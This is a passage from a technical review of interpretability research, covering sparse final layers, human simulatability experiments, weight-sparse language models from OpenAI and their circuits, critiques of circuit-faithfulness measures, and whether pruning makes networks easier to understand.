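where $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a class score. The absolute values set many weights to exactly zero, as in the Lasso, and the squares make the solution more stable when features are correlated. The fit starts with $\lambda$ so large that every weight is zero and lowers it in 100 steps, which gives a series of layers from empty to dense. From this series, Wong and colleagues took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

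On ImageNet, using only about 20 to 30 features per class lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell more on Places-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%. For a classifier that detects insults in online comments, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 77.1%.

With 20 features per class, ResNet-50's last layer is 99% sparse, but that layer holds only about 2 million of the network's 25.6 million weights, so the whole network is about 8% sparse.

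### Listing a dense layer's largest weights

A simpler option is to keep the dense layer and show people only the features with the largest weights. Lenders do something similar when they give an applicant the main reasons for a decision. To measure how much of a model such a list captures, Wong and colleagues calculated each layer's accuracy using only its top $k$ features by size of weight, and then using only the remaining features.

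| Task | $k$ | Dense: all | Dense: top $k$ | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top $k$ | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10 | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| SST | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
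| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

(Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to mislead the network.)

The dense and sparse layers differ most on SST, where the language model BERT labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The dense layer is barely better than chance with only its top five features, and it loses almost no accuracy without them. In the sparse layer, five features account for all of the accuracy, and the classifier falls to chance without them. The dense layer probably spreads its weight over many correlated features, so no five of them matter much.

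The comment classifiers' test set has equal numbers of each label, so an accuracy of exactly 50% suggests that the classifier gave every comment the same label. Removing features can cause this by pushing every comment's score to one side of the threshold, even if the remaining features still carry information. Adjusting the threshold might recover some accuracy, but the top five features alone don't reproduce the dense model's decisions.

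On Places-10, ten features reproduce the dense layer's accuracy, but the remaining features nearly do too. A short list of features can also fail to reproduce a sparse layer's performance. In a classifier for severely toxic comments, the sparse layer scored 67.6% with all its features and 50.0% with its top five.

### Guessing the model's choice

Wong and colleagues also tested simulatability, a person's ability to predict what a model will do. In each task, crowdworkers saw five features that the layer uses for one ImageNet class, without being told which one. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that activates it strongly, with its weight underneath. The workers chose which of three photographs matched the features best. The right answer was the photograph that the model gave the highest probability of being in that class.

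Across 1,000 tasks for each kind of layer, workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. In about three fifths of the tasks, the model had misclassified the correct photograph. Workers scored 57.3% on these tasks with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense one, so with the sparse layer they could predict some of the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

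In both versions of the task, Wong and colleagues showed workers five features, drawn at random from those whose weights were more than 5% of the largest. The sparse layer uses 39 features per class on average, so five of them gave a fair idea of it. The dense layer uses all 2,048, and the accuracy table suggests that even the ten with the largest weights describe it poorly. The study therefore measured how well a small sample represents each layer, not how many features a person can take in.

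The model also ranked the right photograph among the top five of 50,000 for its class, and the others hundreds or thousands of places lower. The network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose features produce clearer synthetic images than a standard network's. Its accuracy with the sparse layer was only 57.7%. Workers would probably find it harder to predict close decisions by a standard network.

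### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features directly and also measured how people used the model. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a linear regression. The features were the model's inputs, such as floor area, and the model had no hidden layers.

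One version of the model used two inputs, adding \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot. The other kept those two weights and added six more inputs. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and for almost all apartments the two versions made the same prediction after rounding. Differences in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

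In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw two inputs with their weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw eight inputs with their weights guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. For ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-input model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-input black box. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

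Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a mistake. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because the bathrooms alone added \$1.05 million. Participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this price than those who couldn't. The number of inputs seemed to make little difference.

A second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, gave the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. This let the experimenters measure the weight of advice,

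$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. It is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. The two-input model with visible weights again had no significant advantage over the eight-input black box. This time, however, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting mistakes.

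Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the weights distracts people from noticing that an apartment is unusual, and that making their own estimate first prevents this. Their fourth experiment supports the idea. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model's mistakes, but not when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout. This experiment used only the two-input model, so showing even two weights was enough to cause the problem.

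The participants were laypeople estimating one kind of price, so experts debugging a model might behave differently. People with the two-input version could also see six facts that the model ignored, which may have made the model look crude. Still, in these experiments, using fewer features helped people predict the model's output but did not improve the decisions they made with it.

### How many features people can follow

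Other studies have also found that simpler models are easier to simulate. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output for a given input, or how a small change to the input would affect the output. Participants were less accurate when the model took more arithmetic operations to run. In a linear model, each additional input adds operations.

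In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that describe a learned image classifier's outputs in terms of named concepts. One explanation of the label "bedroom" uses 37 concepts, adding 4.2 for a bed and subtracting 1.5 for a coffee table. In a study with 125 people, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation had eight concepts and 56.8% when it had 32. Most participants wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

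Short explanations helped participants predict the classifier's output only slightly. Participants who saw eight concepts were correct 64.8% of the time, versus 60.0% for those who saw example images instead, and individual scores varied much more than this difference.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses those findings to count explanations with eight concepts or fewer as suited to people. An explanation within that limit is short, but people may still not understand it.

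The limit applies to the number of concepts in one explanation, and a model's full dictionary can be much larger. *ConSim* (2025) measured simulatability using language models in place of people and tested dictionaries of 3 to 500 concepts. Very large dictionaries often worked best, which the paper attributes to showing only the most important concepts.

### Recent classifiers with five features per class

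A series of image classifiers extends the idea of a sparse last layer. The early ones used Wong and colleagues' elastic-net solver. Later versions give each class a fixed number of features, usually five, and every connection has a weight of 0 or 1. An optimiser chooses the features and assigns them to classes. Further training then adapts the features to their classes, whereas Wong and colleagues kept their features frozen.

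*QPM* (2025) finds that giving every class the same number of features improves accuracy. If some classes get fewer, their features become less general, because identifying the class depends more on each one. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, build on this model and encourage similar classes to differ in only one feature. When each class uses 3 of 30 features, the model distinguishes two species of cowbird by a feature that responds to a red eye. They report that it reaches 99% of the accuracy of classifiers without these restrictions.

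This shows that feature sparsity in the last layer is possible with very little loss of accuracy. But the limit of five comes from psychological research on how many items people can handle at once, and the evidence for interpretability comes from metrics of properties such as compactness and contrast between classes. These metrics do not test whether people can predict the model's outputs or notice its errors.

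Two user studies from 2026 bear on the question less directly. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) studies classifiers that first score named concepts and then use a few of them to choose a class. A classifier could choose the right class from five concepts, only two of which are present in the image. It would score well on sparsity and accuracy, but its explanation would be mostly false. The paper's Clarity score therefore also includes precision, the share of active concepts that are present in the image. In the paper's human study, this combined score tracked people's trust much more closely than standard metrics did. Trust is a different outcome from understanding, though, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment shows that the two can differ. Participants reported more confidence in the two-input model with visible weights but did not follow it more closely.

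*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how accurately heatmaps marked the parts of a time series that determined its label. More accurate heatmaps did not always help people predict the label. The series and the decision rule were artificial, and the paper notes that prediction is only one part of understanding. Both studies support the older warning against using a model's formal properties to infer what helps people. The direct evidence on the number of features still comes mainly from the earlier experiments.

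### From few features to an understood model

Each feature entering ResNet-50's last layer is an average over the whole image, so even a class score that uses only five features can depend on every pixel. People may not need to trace a feature back to pixels, though, if they can recognise what activates it.

Wong and colleagues found some evidence that people can recognize the features behind a sparse model's errors. More than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors disappear when a single feature is set to zero. When workers were shown a misclassified image with the top feature for the wrong class, they judged that the feature's pattern was present 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature.

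A feature can also mix several concepts, and using fewer features may make this worse. If 1,000 ImageNet classes each use five features from a set of 50, the average feature serves 100 classes, which are unlikely to share one visible property. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested for mixing by recording which earlier ReLU units were active on images from a feature's classes, then checking whether these activation patterns formed separate clusters. It found 2.6 clusters per feature on a dataset of birds and 4.9 on ImageNet. When a classifier was trained on birds and cars together, some features served both, and the clustering separated the birds from the cars perfectly without using that distinction.

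Splitting the features into separate concepts helps narrow the model's predictions. When Norrenbrock and colleagues connected each class only to the clusters that matched it, the sets of classes needed for an 88% chance of including the right one shrank by a third on ImageNet. This suggests that the mixed features had been raising the scores of unrelated classes. But the 50 features became about 250 concepts, so a person has more to learn even though each class still has a short description. The number of concepts also depends on how the images are described. With other descriptions, the same procedure found between 1.4 and 8.1 concepts per feature on a dataset of cars.

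Naming the features isn't enough to make a model understandable. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier using two different sets of labelled images. The explanation linked hockey arenas to grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one set, and to playthings and roads with the other. They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, toilets were harder to detect than bathrooms, which casts doubt on the idea that the classifier recognises a bathroom by first finding a toilet.

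Another objection is that the sparse layer is part of a new model, so understanding it may not tell us much about the original. Researchers could use the new model instead, although its accuracy is 1.8 percentage points lower on ImageNet and 5.9 points lower on Places-10. They could also use the sparse layer to form hypotheses and test them on the original model.

Wong and colleagues examined a sparse version of a comment classifier that its developers had trained to be less biased. Judging by the sparse layer, the classifier appeared to treat words for religions and other identities as evidence that a comment was harmless. When "christianity" was added to toxic comments, the sparse version classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, and the original classified 62.2% of the same comments as non-toxic. The original therefore had the bias, but the sparse version exaggerated it.

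Finally, correlated features can replace one another. The dense SST layer kept 91.3% accuracy without its top five features, so the information needed for the task must also be available in other features. The few features in a sparse layer are therefore only one of several sets that would work. The elastic net makes the choice less arbitrary because its squared term favours splitting the weight between closely correlated features. These features then tend to enter the layer together, which makes the list more stable but longer.

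The elastic net doesn't help when several features together carry the same information as another feature that is only weakly correlated with each of them. It may then keep either the group or the single feature. The resulting list shows which features the sparse layer uses, but not what information the frozen features lack.

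## Language models trained with sparse weights

A sparse last layer shows which features a class score uses, but the layers that compute those features stay dense. In work published in November 2025 and accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the whole network sparse. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, then looked for the few units and connections that produce simple behaviours.

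### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers much like GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 activations per position. Each training step updates the weights with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent, then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

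Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough to replace one of the remaining nonzero weights. In ordinary pruning followed by retraining, a removed weight stays at zero. Gao and colleagues also keep any weight whose removal would leave a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, because neurons with very few connections tend to stop contributing.

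A second rule keeps only the largest quarter of activations by magnitude at each point where a layer takes in, computes or sends out values. This activation sparsity is in addition to the weight sparsity.

In these models, weight sparsity produces layer-by-layer feature sparsity, because each neuron has nonzero weights on only a few entries of the residual stream. But each neuron can still depend indirectly on every entry. Before each layer, a normalization step divides every entry by the typical size of the whole stream, so changing one entry slightly rescales the others. The top-quarter rule has a similar effect, because raising one activation can push another out of the top quarter. These effects are usually small, but normalization causes problems when researchers later remove parts of the model.

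### Finding circuits with learned masks

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and a third is to complete a line that swaps two variables.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an entry of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or an entry of the residual stream where a layer reads it or adds to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

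Each node $i$ gets a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if a learned number $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The mask replaces the node's activation $x_i$ by

$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\mu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the node's average over the training text. This is mean ablation of every node outside the circuit. The search then minimises

$$\text{task loss} + c \sum_i m_i,$$

where $c$ sets the price of keeping a node. The model's weights stay fixed, and one set of masks has to work for every prompt and every token of a task. Because a step function gives no useful gradient, the search substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.

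Finally, the method adjusts the number of nodes until the loss reaches 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69. The method also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores to minimize the loss, though Gao and colleagues aren't sure this step is justified in general.

### Smaller circuits and their price

Averaged over the tasks, a weight-sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The ratio was similar at other target losses.

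Part of that factor of 16 comes from counting edges rather than nodes. If ten nodes feed ten others, they share 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps ten in a sparse one, but a reader has 20 nodes to understand in both cases. So the sparse model doesn't necessarily use 16 times fewer intermediate quantities.

Gao and colleagues also checked that the model needs these circuits. When they ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell severely. This check was needed because a circuit might be able to do a task that the full model does some other way.

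This check sometimes fails. Yan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 Small with the same kind of method and tested circuits on four tasks. On two of them, ablating the circuit barely reduced the model's preference for the right answer, or increased it. Their model was only about 68% sparse and had no limit on activations, and they ranked nodes by estimated contribution instead of learning masks. Given these differences, the result doesn't contradict the original one, but it suggests that sparse training alone doesn't guarantee that the circuit will be necessary for the task.

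When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because the same number of connections could spread over more neurons. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that the GPU hardware for matrix multiplication is poorly suited to scattered zeros. On NVIDIA's H100, that hardware performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also could not keep circuits interpretable in models with more than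 tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes overcoming this limit as an open challenge.

Factoring an existing model is far cheaper. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with sparse factors and fine-tuned the remaining values, the prediction loss was 3.44. Their sparsely trained model reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text instead of 21 million. (The smaller figure leaves out the text used to train GPT-2 in the first place.)

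### Sparse activations with dense weights

Since these models limit both weights and activations, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from each. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited only activations, so any weight can be nonzero. Their model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, and at most eight of them are active for any token.

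A language model described the texts that activate each neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. These predictions were 87% accurate on average for the sparse model, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse model scored 67%, so extra width explains little of the gain.

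Circuits for single predictions were also small. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to recover at least 95% of the full model's probability for the next word, and the median was 12. Each circuit only has to explain one prompt, which is easier than explaining a whole task. Each neuron also still has a weight from and a weight to each of the 256 entries of the residual stream, so 12 neurons have 6,144 weights. Sparse activations can therefore make neurons easier to describe, but tracing how one neuron affects another is still harder than in a weight-sparse model.

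Gao and colleagues found that weight sparsity and activation sparsity interact. Limiting how many activations could be nonzero improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too strict a limit made it worse. Sparser weights also made the values in the residual stream more concentrated, with most near zero and a few large.

### Closing a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In two steps, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

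First, two neurons in the earliest MLP respond to the token that opened the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two kinds.

Second, a later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position. It uses the detector as the key and the type as the value, while the query is about the same at every position. Suppose that the score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the 49 other tokens. The opening mark's share of the attention is then

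$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 49} \approx 0.89.$$

If the value is $+1$ for a double mark and $-1$ for a single one, the head outputs about $+0.89$ or $-0.89$, and the sign determines the answer.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value for all the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. They also found that, on ordinary code, one node of the circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. They picked this node as a clear example, and some others are less clear.

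In this illustration, the output for a given string depends almost entirely on the opening mark, but the circuit has to find that mark at any position. If we replaced one of the 49 other tokens with an opening single mark, the two marks would each get about 47% of the attention and their values would cancel. The output therefore depends functionally on every token the head can attend to, just as the maximum of $n$ numbers depends on all $n$.

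The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that 41 edges are few enough for someone to trace this mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets

The next circuit has the task of closing a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. It is even smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its output depends on every token in a much stronger sense.

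Each opening bracket sets a value $v_j$ in an early attention head. The head's queries are close to zero, so, like a head with no query or key weights, it outputs the average

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j.$$

If $v_j$ is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, $d$ is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A second attention head applies a threshold to $d$. Its softmax has an extra constant in the denominator, called an attention sink, which absorbs nearly all the attention when $d$ is small. When $d$ is large enough, the head attends to the text instead and raises the score of the double bracket.

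The correct output depends on how deeply the list is nested, but this circuit measures $d$, the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. In a text of 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives $d = 0.05$ and two give 0.10, so the circuit closes both lists correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, two brackets again give 0.05, and the circuit wrongly closes it with a single bracket. In a 20-token text, an extra opening bracket in an earlier comment raises $d$ for a flat list from 0.05 to 0.10, so the circuit wrongly closes the list with two brackets.

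Gao and colleagues observed both predicted mistakes. A comment with unmatched brackets led the model to close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists led the full, unpruned model to close them with only one. They call the second failure context dilution. Dense models of similar capability also made this mistake, which suggests that they may rely on an average too. Nobody had used these inputs to find the circuit, so the successful predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its low loss on the task.

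In most of these models, the text can be up to 256 tokens long, and the average includes every token. Changing any ordinary token to an opening bracket raises $d$ by $1/n$. A short list of important tokens would therefore leave out part of the calculation, even though we can describe the calculation in two sentences.

The count of seven nodes also involves some simplification by hand. In the bracket-counting model, a later attention layer repeats and amplifies the average, and the last MLP helps compute the answer. The researchers removed these parts and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested whether the removed parts were redundant. Replacing them with linear functions of earlier values avoided about 80% of the loss caused by setting them to zero, which supports the simplification as an approximation.

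These circuits came from the tasks that looked easiest, and each took a researcher about a day of work. In a third task, tracking the type of a variable, the model appeared to use two attention heads. The first copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its type, and the second later uses the name to look up the type. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly interpretable.

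### Bridges to dense models

So far, the circuits explain only models trained to be sparse. To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. The bridge at each layer has one map that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another that converts them back.

In addition to making the translation accurate, training runs the first layers of one model, translates the activations, and finishes with the other model's layers, with the goal of matching the original dense model's prediction. This encourages the two models to represent similar information at the same depth. Because a network with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible mixtures, training includes only runs with a single switch between models.

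A bridge can also carry an intervention. Suppose a sparse node has activation $a$ for a double-quoted string and $a'$ for a single-quoted one. The change to the dense activations is

$$\Delta h = \alpha\,(a' - a)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the node and $\alpha$ sets the strength, from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied this change to a dense model after a double-quoted string, the probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar intervention made the model more likely to end a line with a colon, though less strongly.

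These two results are preliminary, and both come from small four-layer models. They show that the bridge found directions in the dense model that affect the right output, but the dense model could compute those directions differently from the sparse one.

### Does the circuit match the model?

Researchers often measure the faithfulness of a circuit by how much of the model's performance it retains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

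$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average score on a task for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, or the model with everything ablated, $\varnothing$. If these scores are 4.6, 5 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A companion measure, completeness, tests whether ablating the circuit destroys the performance.

A circuit can score well on the first measure and still work differently from the model. In 2026, a researcher outside OpenAI repeated the main experiments on simple English stories and found several such circuits.

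The basic result mostly held up across three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the question mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. He counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage on the pronoun tasks isn't just due to having fewer weights per node.

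He then changed the first task into nonsense, so that the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The mask search still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the sensible version. The larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but there was no reason for the model to contain any circuit for the nonsense task.

This is partly because there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose a circuit of 30 nodes from 10,000. Ablating a node also changes the values that reach later nodes, so the search can create a new computation from existing weights by choosing which nodes to remove.

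In other cases, nodes had different functions before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name to determine the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys for that head, so the head averaged over all tokens. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only values that were large at names and near zero elsewhere. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

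The clearest test used new prompts. In the training prompts for the "him" or "her" task, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. In 100 runs of the mask search, 77 circuits reached the target loss, but many of them used the second rule and gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts. By the measure above, these circuits look faithful on the training prompts but fail completely on the same-gender ones.

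### How normalization amplifies what is left

The normalization step gives the search another way to reach a low loss. In simplified form, it divides the residual stream by its size $R$, so a component $c$ in the direction that favours the right answer becomes $c/R$.

Suppose that 50 nodes each add 0.2 in this direction, so $c = 10$, and that $R = 50$. The normalized component is then 0.2. If pruning keeps only five of these nodes and removes most of the rest of the stream, so that $c = 1$ and $R = 2$, the component rises to 0.5. The circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, even though it has lost nine tenths of the evidence for that answer. If $R$ had stayed at 50, the component would have fallen to 0.02.

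Such a circuit looks sufficient because the division amplifies whatever is left. With $R$ kept at its value in the full model, the circuits in the replication needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Zhang found the same problem in vision models and limited the amplification there.

Keeping $R$ fixed made circuits do better on same-gender prompts in a model with a residual stream of 3,072 entries, but worse in a model with 1,024. The search settings may explain some of that difference, since they were chosen separately for each case.

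### What the critique applies to

These results show that the mask search can produce misleading circuits, but not that sparse training fails to make models simpler. The researcher who found them also limits his conclusion to the mask search.

His circuits also differ from the original ones. He set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their means. In hindsight, he thinks using the means might have been more faithful, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes.

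Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for a random mask, but the search tries many masks and keeps those with the lowest loss, so it can find the rare cases where unusual activations help. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) similarly argues that both zero and mean ablation can produce circuits that reflect compensation instead of the model's normal mechanism. The paper instead uses replacement activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different right answer.

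With that alternative, if a variable has the same name in both prompts, swapping activations between them never disturbs the part of the model that carries the name, so the circuit can leave it out. Gao and colleagues found this method easier to do well on but the resulting circuits less satisfying. Another remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit rather than all of them at once. A circuit that works only because the effects of the missing parts happen to cancel would then fail on many of the subsets.

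The evidence for the string and bracket circuits goes beyond their low loss. The researchers checked individual nodes of the string circuit on ordinary code, and the bracket circuit predicted mistakes in the full model. The 16-fold difference has less support because it averages circuits from an automatic search over 20 tasks, and nobody examined most of those circuits by hand. The necessity test shows that the full model uses the nodes in those circuits, but not that it uses them in the same way the circuits do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test, in which any irrelevant node could take any value it has on ordinary text.

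### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights rather than tasks or circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they ask whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters, across all the text the model was trained to predict.

In one method, researchers set a single MLP weight to zero, run the model on a sample of text, and record where its predictions change most. A language model reads the passages where this happens and writes up to 100 small Python functions, each meant to pick out the affected positions. One function might return true at the words "import" and "from".

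To score a function, they restore the weight only where the function is true and measure how much of the damage this repairs. They call that fraction the recovery. They then restore the weight only where the function is false, which gives the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions means that a function picking positions at random could score only about 0.5.

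The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The first column uses the text the functions came from, and the second uses new text. The last column requires a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model of Gao and colleagues, about 99% sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model from the replication, about 98% sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
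| Dense story model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to pass the strictest test as those in the dense one. Part of the reason may be that a sparse model uses far fewer weights, so removing one has a larger effect that is easier to measure. But sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

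The abstract reports that 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a suitable description, which matches none of the columns. The ICML listing of the study, under the title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the second column. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

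Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters of the sparse models have an explanation if we count the zeros, which do nothing. In a model that is 99% sparse, this would be true even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. Under the strictest test, 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model have no reliable description.

A description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. It can still show detail that a neuron's activations don't. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, so "detects numbers" covers several separate conditions.

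The functions mostly test the current token or its neighbours, so some weights may fail because the right description, such as being the subject of a sentence, is hard to write in this form. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could test only the current token, the best score was $-0.98$, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing them to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83, which shows that the effect of even a single weight can depend on several tokens.

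## Are pruned networks easier to interpret?

Gao and colleagues made their models sparse during training, but people usually get a sparse network by training a dense one and then pruning it. If pruning also made networks easier to interpret, anyone who prunes a model to compress it would get that benefit without extra work. Researchers have looked for this benefit in single units, learned features, maps of important pixels, and circuits.

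### Single units

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possibilities. Pruning might clear away weights that obscure a simpler function, it might squeeze too many concepts into too few weights, or it might make no difference. They tested ResNet-50 with network dissection, which looks for units that respond to concepts people recognise. The method uses images in which people have labelled the pixels with colours, textures, objects and scenes. If $A$ is the set of pixels where a unit is unusually active and $L$ is the set with a given label, the match is

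$$\frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|}.$$

A unit counts as interpretable if its match with some concept exceeds 0.05. This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share about a tenth of their area.

In each round, Frankle and Bau removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. With 16.8% of the weights left, the last group of layers had about as many interpretable units as before pruning. Below that, the number gradually fell, starting at about the same point as accuracy. (According to the abstract, the decline started later, after more than 90% of the weights had been removed.) Pruning didn't increase the number of interpretable units at any stage.

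The number of interpretable units can stay stable during pruning even when individual units change. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and used an automated score to estimate how easily someone could predict which images activate a unit after seeing examples that activate it strongly and weakly. The correlation between this score and the share of weights pruned was close to zero (0.092). One of their pruning methods removed whole input channels from a layer, so the layer's outputs depended on fewer of the available features.

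Networks with an accuracy of 0.1% could also score highly. As von Rad and Seuffert point out, a unit that responds to one colour is easy to predict even if the network's final answers are almost random. The score therefore measures whether units are predictable, which is only part of understanding a decision.

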